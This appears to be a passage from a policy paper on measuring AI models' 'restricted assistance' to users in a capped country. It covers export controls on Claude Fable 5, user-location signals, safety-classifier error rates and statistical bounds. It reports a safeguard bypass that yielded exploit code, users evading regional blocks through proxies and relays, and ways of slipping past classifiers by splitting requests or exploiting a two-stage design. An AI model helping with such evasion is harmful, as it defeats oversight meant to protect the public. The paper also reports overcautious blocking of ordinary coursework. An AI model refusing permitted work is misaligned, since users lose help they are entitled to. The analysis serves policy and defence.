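Sanctions law is another possible basis. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review notes. But the statute that authorizes them forbids controls on "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

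The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote use of controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June. The law firm Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips and servers, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes it as a restriction on China's remote access to advanced computing. The export rules now cover some cloud access, which they did not in July, but the new rule limits access to computing power, not to a model's answers.

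### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company for a particular export without public rule-making. This one required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

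The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and within hours Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, though its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it did this because the order applied immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

More warning would have solved only part of the problem, because many requests come from a customer's software rather than a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the order could also apply to foreign staff and contractors whose employer's internal tools or automated agents call the model for them. The provider then sees only the employer's API key. The employer may know who is behind each request, but it has to check that person's nationality and pass the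 result to the provider.

#### Why the government acted

The letter's stated concern was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The immediate cause was a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

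David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the administration's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

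Some export lawyers found the order unsurprising in principle. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

#### Anthropic's reply and the critics

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known flaws. The company wrote that probably no provider can prevent every such bypass, so a policy of recalling a model over a single one would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set by statute.

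Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result holds, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them very little of what the report described.

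*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a critical commentary, makes the related complaint that the order did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, objects more to the method and calls the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the government overstated the risk and gave allies reason to doubt American suppliers.

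A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

#### How it ended

On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms on routine programming work.

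The controls ended because the two sides agreed on better safeguards, not because anyone had found a way to sort users by nationality. But the letter of 26 June made partial access possible by replacing a class of forbidden people with a list of permitted organisations. Anthropic could check whether a customer was on the list without establishing the nationality of everyone who worked there. This favours using the licence for named users alongside a regional cap, at least for laboratories that regularly need restricted assistance.

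The order was also an unusually hard test of attribution because it set a limit of zero for foreigners and took effect at once. A cap that allowed for some error and came with a few months' notice would be easier for the provider to meet, particularly if it used location and ownership instead of nationality.

### What region settings control

Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish lists of the places they serve and try to keep everyone else out. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its Supported Regions Policy to exclude companies more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. That is close to the combined test in the invented rule. But these policies block a country from the whole service, so they involve no counting, and each provider writes its own policy and can change it.

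Region settings for computation control where the model runs, which can differ from where the user is. For example, customers of Anthropic's API can set `inference_geo`, whose values in May 2026 were "us" and "global", according to Ansari. If a user in $J$ chooses "us", the computation happens in the United States, but the answer still goes to $J$ and should count against $J$'s cap. A report of all requests by `inference_geo` would therefore not show where the users were.

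Such a setting can still affect a meter, because it may determine which records exist. Ansari notes that on Google's Vertex AI, request-and-response logging for other companies' models works only if the customer picks a regional endpoint (a server address tied to one region) rather than the global one. The logs go into a database that belongs to the customer. A law that relied on these logs would have to require customers to use regional endpoints and give the provider or verifier a right to the records.

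### Evidence about who is asking

To apply a test of location, nationality or ownership, a provider has to combine signals that it mostly collects for other reasons.

| Signal | What it is evidence of | How it goes wrong | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country where the connection appears to start | Traffic can pass through another country, on purpose or because a company routes it that way | Low, since the provider receives the address anyway |
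| Payment details | The country of the bank or billing address | Someone else may pay, and free accounts have no payment | Moderate: ties the account to a named payer |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People keep numbers when they move, or use someone else's | Moderate: links the same person across services |
| Identity document | The holder's nationality or legal residence | It may be forged or borrowed, and does not show where the holder is | High: often includes a face scan, and a leak does lasting harm |
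| Company ownership | Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | Registers go out of date, and shell companies hide owners | Low for individuals, but commercially sensitive |
| Reseller records | Who bought access from the intermediary | The reseller may not check, or may be unauthorised and keep nothing | High: exposes a whole customer list |

The table gives no error rates because none of these signals comes with one that a regulator could adopt. Ansari's inventory, for example, gives none for identity checks or regional monitoring. Even a rate measured on ordinary users would not show how well a signal works against people who hide their location. A network address usually gives the right country for ordinary users, but it is very little help in locating someone who is hiding.

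A provider could check a random sample of accounts to estimate how often it gets the jurisdiction wrong for honest users, such as travellers who still use a phone number from home. The check would reveal less about deception, since someone using borrowed documents would present them again.

Combining signals helps less when they tend to be wrong together. Suppose network address, payment method and phone number each point to the wrong country 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in one case in 8,000. But someone who buys a ready-made account from a reseller may get all three from the same source, so they can all agree on the wrong country. In the worst case, all three are wrong as often as any one of them, in one case in 20. A verifier should therefore check where the signals came from as well as how many agree.

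No signal works for every test, either. A passport is evidence of nationality, but its owner may live anywhere. Ownership records don't show which employee is making a request. A strong argument for a location-based rule is that it can be applied to most people without collecting identity documents. Data-protection law may limit that collection anyway. Anthropic already collects identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances, but asking every user for a passport would be a much larger step.

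Resale is the hardest case, because the provider may have good evidence about the reseller and none about the person asking. US chip rules deal with this by making the intermediary responsible. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the company that ends up with the chips to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks and to prevent unauthorised remote access. (The rule is also a kind of regional cap, because it limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to US customers.) An AI rule could likewise require authorised resellers to record and report each customer's country, but it would not reach unauthorised resellers. In one of the biological cases that Anthropic has described, an account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

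### Weapons work from blocked regions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows that determined users can get around regional controls. It describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, involving three users or groups in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia. None of the six used Fable or Mythos models.

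A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

In Russia, a small freelance team built control software for a swarm of attack drones and tested it on real circuit boards. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for foreign goods for government and defence industry customers, and wrote briefings about getting round European trade controls. The team and the manager hid their location from Anthropic by sending their traffic through servers elsewhere.

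One of the users in China posed as a US defence manufacturer while drafting a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Another built software for choosing which radars and air-defence sites to jam or attack, and partway through changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The third gathered public information about directed-energy weapons and their suppliers for briefings to senior Chinese officials.

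Anthropic found most of these cases through investigations into suspected weapons development. Its investigators had access to the conversations, which contained many clues about who was asking, such as the language of a government tender, a customer's name or a set of coordinates. The content of requests is therefore evidence of jurisdiction, and perhaps the best evidence when the ordinary signals have been faked. But it is also the most intrusive kind to collect, and a provider can't read every conversation to find out where each user lives.

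Providers can also discover an account's jurisdiction late. The Russian drone team created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons project in mid-May. It used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, which gave Anthropic little reason to look closely at them. Under a quarterly cap, a provider might report its total before learning that an account belonged to $J$. The rule should therefore require providers to correct earlier reports when they identify such an account, and specify whether a corrected total above the cap counts as a violation.

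Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't use them to estimate how often users in blocked regions get through. But they show that some do, even when a provider actively tries to keep them out. A provider therefore can't prove that it had no use from $J$ just by saying that it does not serve $J$.

### Requests of unknown origin

Some users will leave no usable evidence of where they are, and others will leave conflicting evidence, so the rule has to settle in advance how to count the answers they receive. The safer default is to count a restricted answer against $J$ unless the provider has evidence that it belongs elsewhere, because a provider could lower its total by checking less if the default were "not from $J$". The invented rule could require two signals from independent sources, no signal that points to $J$, and, for a business customer, a parent company outside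 $J$. If several countries have caps, an answer of unknown origin counts against each of them.

This default can penalise people in $J$. Suppose users there receive 1,200 restricted answers in a quarter, and users of unknown origin receive 1,000. The provider must report 2,200, over the cap of 2,000, even though most of the 1,000 answers may have gone to other countries. Laboratories in $J$ could then lose access because of anonymous users elsewhere.

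To avoid that, the provider could refuse restricted assistance to anyone whose jurisdiction it cannot determine. Most users would never face a location check, because $a_i$ does not affect the total when $c_i$ is 0. A request for a bread recipe, for example, adds nothing to any cap, so the provider has no reason to establish where the person is. It can wait until the classifier flags a request and only then ask for stronger evidence of location.

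A check triggered by the classifier does nothing, however, about restricted answers that the classifier misses. If the provider has also put the user in the wrong country, the answer disappears from $J$'s count altogether. Suppose the provider attributes 5 billion requests in a quarter to other countries, and 0.1% of those really came from $J$. That is an accuracy of 99.9%, yet 5 million requests are missing from $J$'s records. The number of restricted answers among them is

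$$5{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times r,$$

where $r$ is the share of the misplaced requests that received a restricted answer.

In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier missed ten restricted answers. At that rate, the 5 million misplaced requests would add only 50 uncounted restricted answers, well below the cap of 2,000. But people who conceal their location probably want restricted help more often than the average user does. If 400 in every million misplaced requests received a restricted answer, those answers alone would reach the cap. At 1,000 per million, the provider would have delivered 5,000 restricted answers to $J$ without including them in its count for $J$.

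The upper bound therefore needs an allowance for misplaced requests, and the average user's rate is the wrong one to use for it. The provider could estimate $r$ from accounts it has banned for evading regional restrictions, since it knows those accounts were misplaced and may still have their conversations. The estimate would cover only the evaders it caught.

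## Recognising restricted assistance in a request or answer

Once a provider knows which country a request counts against, it has to decide whether the answer is restricted assistance. That decision sets $c_i$ in the formula for the total. Nobody can read billions of answers a quarter, so a capability classifier labels nearly all of them and people review only a few.

### From written rules to a flag

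A classifier begins as a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls these rules a constitution. Anthropic develops training examples from them and uses the examples to train a model smaller than Claude. The classifier has to be fast because it runs during the conversation.

A classifier typically gives a text a higher score the more the text resembles restricted examples. The provider picks a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it. The provider can score the request, the answer or both. For a regional cap, the answer matters more, because an innocent-looking request may draw out detailed instructions and an alarming one may get a refusal.

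OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies which part of a written list of threats, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which detect patterns in the numbers inside the answering model as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user until a separate check finishes.

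A meter could use the labels from OpenAI's second stage, since a type of threat is closer to a legal category than a simple flag is. But the meter would miss any message that the fast classifier in the first stage wrongly treats as off-topic, because that message never reaches the second model.

### Which outcomes are supply

A flag doesn't show whether the user received anything. That depends on what the provider does next.

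| What happens | Does restricted assistance reach the user? | What the meter should record |
|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks the request before any text appears | No | Nothing |
| The provider stops the answer part-way | Possibly | One answer, if the delivered part meets the rule's tests |
| A weaker model answers instead | Possibly | One answer, if the weaker model's text meets the tests |
| The provider flags the answer but delivers it | Yes, if the flag is right | One answer |
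| A later review flags an answer already delivered | Yes, if the flag is right | One answer, added to the earlier total |
| The classifier raises no flag | Sometimes | Nothing, so the upper bound needs an allowance for misses |

Falling back to a weaker model is the easiest outcome to miscount. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, one of Anthropic's Opus models answers the user. Anthropic chose this because Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so gives a malicious user less help. But the invented rule's three tests don't depend on how models compare, and an Opus answer might meet all three, so the provider has to classify that answer too.

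### Why a blocking classifier gives a poor count

Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to. The margin also makes attempts to get round the classifier less effective, because many of them move a request only slightly past the boundary and obtain an answer that was blocked purely out of caution.

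Lowering the threshold also causes many more false alarms. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them for restricted assistance, the classifier missed ten and raised about 1,000 false alarms. If the provider lowers the threshold until the miss rate is 1% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the classifier flags 99 of the 100, along with about 50,000 harmless requests. If the provider blocks everything flagged, one restricted answer gets through instead of ten.

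That trade is good for safety, but it makes the flags a bad basis for a count, because only about one in 500 is now correct. If the provider delivered the flagged answers and counted them all, one month's count would be about 25 times the quarterly cap of 2,000, almost entirely because of people asking ordinary questions. It would be better to keep the wide test for blocking and to count delivered answers using a narrower test, closer to the wording of the rule.

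### The record of Claude Fable 5

A safety margin can be very wide, as it was for Fable 5. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. By June 2026 Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek their help. It therefore launched Fable 5 with most biology and chemistry requests routed to Opus 4.8.

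Anthropic reported that Fable 5's combined safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks by Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent probe, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions. They blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology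 could be chance, but the classifier was clearly not separating coursework from research. A regulator that used the classifier's flags to measure dangerous help would have rated high-school biology at least as worrying as virology.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower version of the classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. Requests Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

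It isn't clear what fell by 85%. The August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, in which case the overall fall was probably smaller. Neither announcement gives a miss rate, which is a more serious gap for metering. In August Anthropic wrote only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

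The rewrite also shows why counts of flags can't be compared over time. In the July to September 2026 quarter, such a count would have dropped sharply in the sixth week even if users had kept asking the same questions. The rule for a regional cap should therefore fix the version of the classifier used for counting, as it does the version of the category. If the provider has to change the classifier mid-quarter, it could run the new version on the quarter's earlier answers, if it still has them.

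### What other classifiers miss

OpenAI has published more about misses. The figures below come from its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and include results of tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

| System and test | Share missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology overall | 5.2% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, requests | 12.3% | No figure |
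| GPT-5.6 monitor, answers | 10.3% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards, prompts about novel threats | 6.5% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's test | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's test | 17.1% | 4.7% |

OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 monitor on deliberately difficult material: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its own investigations and synthetic examples. The monitor did better overall than on requests or answers alone, presumably because it can catch in the answer what it missed in the request. If misses on requests and answers were independent, only about 1.3% of cases would escape both checks, but the overall miss rate is four times that. If "overall" means that either check was enough to catch a case, conversations disguised well enough to pass one check often pass the other too.

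SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's whole system refused, so its figures include refusals by the main model. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the miss rate roughly halved, while the share of harmless requests refused rose almost fivefold. A provider makes this trade-off when it widens a safety margin, although OpenAI also changed the model and its training.

The disagreement about GPT-5.6 matters more for a regional cap. OpenAI measured a miss rate of about 5%, while SecureBio measured about 34%. They tested different examples, and SecureBio decided for itself which requests the system should refuse. Suppose users in $J$ make 10,000 restricted requests in a quarter and the provider tries to block them all. At OpenAI's rate, 520 would get through, well under the cap of 2,000, but at SecureBio's rate the provider would break the law by letting 3,380 through.

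A published error rate can't be used directly in a regional count, because the classifier's category may differ from the rule's. SecureBio has cautioned that answers the system does not refuse can vary a good deal in how risky they are, so some of its misses might not meet the invented rule's tests. False-alarm rates also depend on the category. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", so it counts blocking a legitimate virologist's dual-use question as correct, while a regulator with a narrower category would count it as a false alarm. Someone has to measure the classifier again, using the rule's category and examples that resemble the traffic from $J$.

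### Five research projects that content could not settle

A classifier can be wrong about what a text contains. Anthropic often knew what the text contained in the five biological cases in its September 2026 threat report, but still couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate. All five involved working scientists who reached Claude from places Anthropic doesn't serve or through hidden intermediaries. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

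The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks or months of severe pain and fever, in ways that might make it spread more easily or escape immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic became more suspicious because the application suggested civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research. The documents emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

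In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. This work might help health authorities recognise a pandemic strain early if one emerges naturally, or help someone create one. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of content, so the researcher's exchanges were all with two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical, such as data analysis and study planning. Some of those answers might still count under a cap, so a meter has to cover a provider's old and cheap models as well as its best.

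The third case was another grant application, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The research aimed to identify the genes that let these viruses disable a host's defences, and to show that deleting one of them weakens the virus in mice. The same knowledge is also useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. Opus 5 drafted the whole application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it. Opus 5 also takes over when Fable 5's biology classifier fires, which is a good reason not to record a fallback as zero supply.

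The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a system for designing improved versions of them. The stated aim was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier largely left both projects alone because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge new compounds.

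Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work. Even an honest statement of purpose might not help, because most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated every such user as a weapons developer would therefore be wrong most of the time.

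The invented rule avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the user's intent. If an answer about a listed virus is detailed enough and hard to find elsewhere, it counts toward the cap, whether the user is developing a vaccine or a weapon. But this means legitimate research uses up the cap unless approved users have a separate route.

But leaving out intent doesn't make every answer classifiable. In the fifth case, the text did not clearly identify the toxin, so nobody could reliably check it against a closed list. A newly designed venom molecule would not be on the list. In the first case, a classifier could have scored two accounts of the same research differently because one described gained functions and the other lost ones. Auditors would need context from outside the answer, such as the user's institution and earlier conversations. Regulators should be cautious about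 generalising from these cases, since Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to repeat its judgement.

### Work spread over sessions and accounts

A classifier that scores one message at a time will also miss restricted assistance that arrives in small pieces. The weapons developers in Anthropic's report split their work across many sessions, and no single session from the Yemeni cell revealed the full purpose. In the Russian procurement case, each request for a quotation or a list of suppliers looked ordinary.

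OpenAI expects something similar in biology, where it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. It therefore worries more about persistent probing than about one answer slipping past one safeguard. This makes restricted assistance easier to recognise from an account's activity than from a single message. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. The reviewers can look for a pattern of escalation. Depending on what they find, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, block more strictly, ask the user to apply for approved access, or suspend the account.

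Account-level review would also improve a count, but the rule has to define how to count what reviewers find. Suppose a reviewer finds that 40 answers, none restricted by itself, together give instructions for a listed subject. The invented rule tests each answer separately, so none of them would count. The regulator could instead count all 40 once a reviewer has established the connection. That would discourage users from splitting up restricted requests, but it would make the total depend more on human judgement and sometimes change a figure the provider had already reported.

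An account also doesn't always represent one person. One group may use nine accounts, as the Russian drone team did, and one account may serve a dozen unrelated customers, as the relay in the orthopoxvirus case did. OpenAI lets business customers attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can act against one user without cutting off everyone else. This works only if the customer reports those identifiers honestly. Some API requests also carry no lasting identifier, so OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehaving agents can't link them into one conversation.

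Reviewing an account's history requires keeping a record of it. In June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater capability, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly because some attacks operate across many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every instance of human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers with trade secrets or patient records still lose some privacy. Zero data retention avoids that loss, but the platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero retention to hide content.

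A thirty-day retention period is also too short for a quarterly cap. By the end of September the provider would have deleted July's conversations, so nobody could review them again or score them with a corrected classifier. The provider would have to classify answers as it delivers them and keep either the flagged answers or a random sample until the auditors finish.

Anthropic has since announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Business customers store the data in cloud systems that they control, automated checks still look for misuse, and by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. The arrangement suits a bank worried about leaks, but under a regional cap it would leave the evidence with the party whose use the verifier wants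 to count. A weapons laboratory's parent company, for example, could be reviewing its own staff. A law would have to require such customers to preserve the records and give the verifier a way to check them.

### Could activation logs replace the text?

A provider might avoid keeping conversations if it could classify use from records of the model's internal activity. Ansari assesses one such proposal for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. A provider that logged which experts were active would learn something about the type of work without storing the user's words.

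The types are very broad. Ansari's examples are reasoning-heavy work, knowledge recall, code generation and multimodal use, which involves images or sound as well as text. Questions about how a vaccine works and how a weapon works could both be knowledge recall. The proposal does not show that expert logs can tell such questions apart, so a verifier could not use the logs to set $c_i$.

Ansari rates the idea as near-term because every mixture-of-experts model already produces this information when it runs. Providers would need to record it and build a system for regulators to use, which no vendor in the inventory offers. Ansari considers twelve combinations of adversary role and capability. The logs are adequate for none of them, partly useful for four, inadequate for four and not applicable to four.

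OpenAI's activation classifiers are a more promising use of a model's internal numbers, because OpenAI trains them to detect harmful content rather than a general type of work. But OpenAI uses them only to decide when to look more closely, and a separate check makes the final decision. OpenAI also has to train and tune a separate classifier for each model, since activation patterns differ between models. A verifier therefore could not apply one standard activation test to every provider, and would have to measure the test's errors again whenever a provider released a new model.

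## Turning imperfect flags into an upper bound

If users in $J$ send 200 million requests in a quarter, the provider reaches a cap of 2,000 restricted answers when just one answer in 100,000 is restricted. Classifier flags can't measure a share that small, so the provider needs another way to put an upper bound on the total.

### Why a count of flags proves nothing

Anthropic has published flag rates for classifiers that detect CBRN content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that a new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges when run silently on the company's real traffic. An earlier system had refused 0.38%. In a country with 200 million requests, those rates would produce 100,000 and 760,000 flags. Even the better system would flag 50 times as many answers as the cap allows.

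The table assumes that the provider delivers all answers and runs a classifier over them afterwards. The classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

| Restricted answers delivered | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 500 | 450 | 100,000 | 100,450 | 0.4% |
| 2,000 (the cap) | 1,800 | 99,999 | 101,799 | 1.8% |
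| 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,995 | 108,995 | 8.3% |

A provider that supplied nothing restricted and one that exactly reached the cap differ by less than 2% in total flags, and ordinary changes in use could easily hide that difference. For example, if a new school term brought more biology homework and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.05% to 0.051%, the classifier would produce 2,000 extra false flags, more than all the correct flags at the cap.

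### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Their standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Let $p$ be the true share of restricted answers, $f$ the share that the classifier flags, $m$ its miss rate and $b$ its false-alarm rate. Flags come from restricted answers that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

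$$f = (1-m)\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{f-b}{1-m-b}.$$

At the cap, the table has 101,799 flags, so $f$ is 0.0508995%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.05% and dividing by 0.8995 gives 0.001%, or 2,000 answers. The correction is exact if the provider knows both error rates precisely.

Suppose the provider believes the false-alarm rate is 0.05% when it is really 0.051%. A provider that delivered nothing restricted would get a corrected total of about 2,220 and appear to break the law. If the real rate is 0.049%, a provider that delivered 2,000 restricted answers would get a corrected total of about −220. The total is negative because the formula subtracts more false alarms than the classifier raised. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two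 main faults. The other is that users often treat the error rates as certain, although they come from limited test data.

That second fault can matter even when the condition is fairly common. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 women known not to have HIV.

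An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, early in the Covid-19 pandemic is closer to the metering problem. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive (1.5%), and the test had given two false positives among 401 samples known to be negative (0.5%). *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) puts the share of people with antibodies at 1.89%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data alone could not rule out zero, although common sense could, because the county has about two million people. A verifier can't rule out zero by common sense, because the provider may be claiming a total near zero.

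In Santa Clara the share of positive tests was three times the false-alarm rate, but in $J$ the share that the verifier wants to detect is one-fiftieth of the false-alarm rate. To estimate the total to within 2,000 answers with 95% confidence, the provider would have to test its classifier on about 24 million answers already known to be harmless. Better formulas for the interval can't remove that requirement, but they are still worth using. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* that conventional intervals may contain the true value less often than they should when a condition is rare.

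The provider can avoid the false-alarm problem by having people read all 100,000 flagged answers and discard the mistakes, but this doesn't count the restricted answers that the classifier missed. Suppose the reviewers confirm 1,800 restricted answers. The true total would be about 1,900, just under the cap, at OpenAI's 5.2% miss rate for GPT-5.6, but about 2,720 at SecureBio's 33.8%. The provider therefore needs to check for misses in its own traffic from $J$ by looking at answers that the classifier did not flag.

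### What a clean random sample proves

An auditor can draw unflagged answers at random and have reviewers read them. If the reviewers find nothing restricted, the share of restricted answers among the unflagged ones is probably small, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on it.

Let $p$ now be the share of unflagged answers that are restricted. The chance that one random answer is harmless is $1-p$, so the chance that $n$ of them are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty event:

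$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 random answers are all harmless, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of the rest are restricted. This bound, called the rule of three, is 3 divided by the sample size. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

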